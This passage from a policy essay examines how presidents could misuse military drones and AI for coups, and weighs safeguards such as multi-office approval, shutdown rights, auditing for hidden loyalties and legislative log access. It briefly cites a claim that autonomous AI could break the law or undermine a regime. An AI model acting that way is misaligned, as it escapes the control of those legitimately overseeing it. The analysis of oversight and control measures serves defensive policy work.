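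In December 2024, less than three months after Seoul hosted the second REAIM summit, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Legislators voted against martial law within hours, but drones that obeyed every order from the president's office might have kept them out of the building.

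For now, armed forces depend on people even when they use autonomous weapons. Someone has to refuel, repair and arm the 200 drones, and if the mechanics walked out, the president would soon be unable to use them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises another objection, arguing that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in any human sense and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Hackers could turn the state's systems against it, and autonomous AI could break the law or undermine the regime.

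The warning about hackers is a good reason for a president to hesitate before running a whole fleet from one office. The argument about loyalty is weaker, because he needs only obedience from the drones, perhaps for a few days, until his opponents have given up or fled.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes cases in which AI "behaves as its operators intend" among the ways power could become concentrated. But it adds that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so anyone predicting one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors offer a partial answer, which is that AI could replace the people who would have refused. Courts, legislatures and strikes could still matter, but how much would depend on how far automation had gone.

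### The coup report's safeguards and the declarations

The table sets some of the report's proposals against the closest wording in the declarations.

| Proposed safeguard | Closest wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No one person directs enough military AI to seize power | "Clear chains of command and control" (Pathways, 20) | A limit on how much one person may command |
| Armed forces buy military AI from several suppliers | None | The whole safeguard |
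| AI follows the law and refuses to help with a coup | Use in line with "applicable national and international law" (Blueprint, 9b) | A recommendation to build refusal into the system |
| Auditors check AI for hidden loyalties | "Auditable by their relevant defense personnel" (Declaration, F) | Auditors from outside the defence ministry |
| Legislatures have the technical expertise to oversee AI | "Robust national oversight mechanisms" (Blueprint, 10) | A commitment to create them and not just discuss them |

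Building refusal into a weapon would be hard to reconcile with Paragraph J. If a drone rejected an order to fire on parliament, a general could call that unintended behaviour and have engineers remove the restriction. To prevent this, the state would have to define refusing unlawful orders as one of the drone's intended functions. Forethought lists other unsettled questions, including which laws an AI system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. Mistakes in either direction could do harm, since a drone that wrongly refuses a lawful order may leave soldiers undefended.

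The coup report also proposes writing rules against coups into government contracts with AI companies. Suppliers can find it hard to impose limits, as a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic objected to the use of its technology for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The government moved to end some of Anthropic's contracts, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Even a supplier with strong contract terms may not know when a government breaks them, because such contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data.

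### Should an interstate text deal with constitutional command?

Defenders of the declarations can reply that they were never meant to prevent coups. They can argue that each country's constitution determines who commands its armed forces, and that other governments have no right to rewrite it. A text that attempted to change those arrangements would also have attracted fewer endorsements. Bahrain, whose king is supreme commander of its armed forces, helped lead one of the Declaration's working groups, but might well have stayed away if the text had limited how much power one person could hold.

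The autonomous weapons talks in November 2026 support this prediction. Some delegations rejected a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Governments that rejected a mandate to negotiate are unlikely to accept a rule on who commands their drones.

Many governments have already endorsed a text about constitutional command. In December 1994, 52 heads of state or government approved a code of conduct for what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), according to Hennig's *The Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security*. The OSCE's members include Russia, the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Of the five countries that first led the Declaration's working groups, all except Bahrain had accepted the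 code. Like the Declaration, the code is a political commitment, not a treaty.

OSCE's *Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security* (1994) deals with several of the problems that the AI texts leave out:

- Under paragraph 21, "constitutionally established authorities vested with democratic legitimacy" control the armed forces, and each state provides controls to ensure that these authorities fulfil their legal responsibilities.
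- Under paragraph 23, the armed forces are politically neutral.
- Under paragraph 31, commanders must not give orders that violate national or international law.
- Under paragraph 36, any decision to use the armed forces for internal security follows constitutional procedures.
- Under paragraph 37, states do not use their armed forces to limit people's peaceful and lawful exercise of their rights.

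The general at parliament would clearly violate this code. The president's decree is harder to judge, because an elected president is a constitutionally established authority. But if nobody could stop his aides from misusing the drones, critics could say the state lacked the controls in paragraph 21. The code does not forbid appointing loyalists, though an army that served the president's party would not be politically neutral.

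The code's follow-up process also lets governments ask one another for clarification, and states report annually on their national practices, according to the OSCE's *Who We Are*. The United States submitted its reply by diplomatic note (U.S. Mission to the OSCE, 2011).

Such a text has limits. The code did not stop the president of Belarus from using security forces to crush mass protests in 2020. Jonathan Dean, a former American arms negotiator, wrote in *The OSCE "Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security"* that the code was a good idea with imperfect execution and weak follow-up. Governments also agreed on it soon after the Cold War, when democracy was spreading through eastern Europe. The defenders are probably right that a global text with similar wording would fail today, but a smaller group of democracies could still adopt one for military AI.

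### Approval by more than one office

A declaration could recommend that no single office be able to order the deployment of armed autonomous systems at home. The president's aides would then need agreement from someone else, perhaps the defence ministry, before sending the drones into the capital. Forethought suggests related measures, such as a cap on the autonomous force that any one person commands and geofencing, in which software keeps weapons out of a defined area. A second office could hold the key needed to lift that restriction.

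Waiting for two ministries to agree would take too long if missiles were already approaching the capital. The drafters could exempt missile defenses and let a government lift the other limits during an invasion. Because a leader might falsely claim that an invasion was under way, someone outside the leader's office would have to confirm it.

Loyal appointees are a more serious problem, since two offices that answer to the same president may be no more of a check than one. Approval would be a stronger safeguard if one signature came from a judge or a legislative committee, but many armed forces would resist giving either a role in operations. LawAI's title borrows the constitutional term for the Senate's role in appointments. The paper's argument starts from the premise that Congress can regulate only so much in advance, because officials make so many choices in developing and deploying an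 AI system. Legislators might find it easier to judge a particular deployment than to write a rule for every future one.

A bill introduced in Congress by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, according to MeriTalk. Paragraph C of the Declaration gives officials no such power. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force with AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Schiff wants "humans in the chain of command" to exercise responsibility (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*). His bill would help against an uncontrolled machine, but a president could designate a loyal commander.

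Either bill would also be harder to change than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and one of the directive's reviewers, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected the policy to change more often.

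### Shutdown rights outside the tasking chain

Paragraph J could recommend that at least one office with no power to task a system be able to deactivate it. Under such a rule, the president could have moved tasking to his aides, but the duty officers would still have been able to deactivate the system. This wording fits the case of the personal office better than any other, and it does not require other governments to judge whether the president's decree is constitutional.

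An outside shutdown switch could also let a spy, a hacker or a disloyal officer ground the fleet during a real attack, and people plotting a coup might use it to disarm the government's defenders. The state could require two people to operate the switch, limit it to missions at home, and end any shutdown after a day unless a court extends it. These conditions would reduce the risk, but armies would still have good reason to oppose an outside switch for weapons at the front.

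### Logs open to legislatures

Extending Paragraph F to a legislative committee would be a smaller change. Committee members would be cleared to read secret records of who tasked the drones, who could shut them down and when those rights changed. The Pathways text already encourages audit trails but does not specify who should read them. Schiff's bill would require records of decisions and target selection for review after an attack, and Forethought proposes that software automatically flag suspicious activity to oversight bodies.

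MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a planned Pentagon programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such a programme could record drones misidentifying ambulances as trucks, but it might not record five aides using working drones exactly as the president wishes, because nobody would report that as an incident.

Some legislatures already have committees that handle secret intelligence, so the risk of legislators leaking secrets, which governments will raise, is manageable. Governments will also object that logs reveal an abuse only after it has happened, which is fair if the log records only attacks. A log of access rights could show the president's aides taking over the controls weeks before they sent the drones anywhere, but the warning would help only if the committee was willing to act on it.
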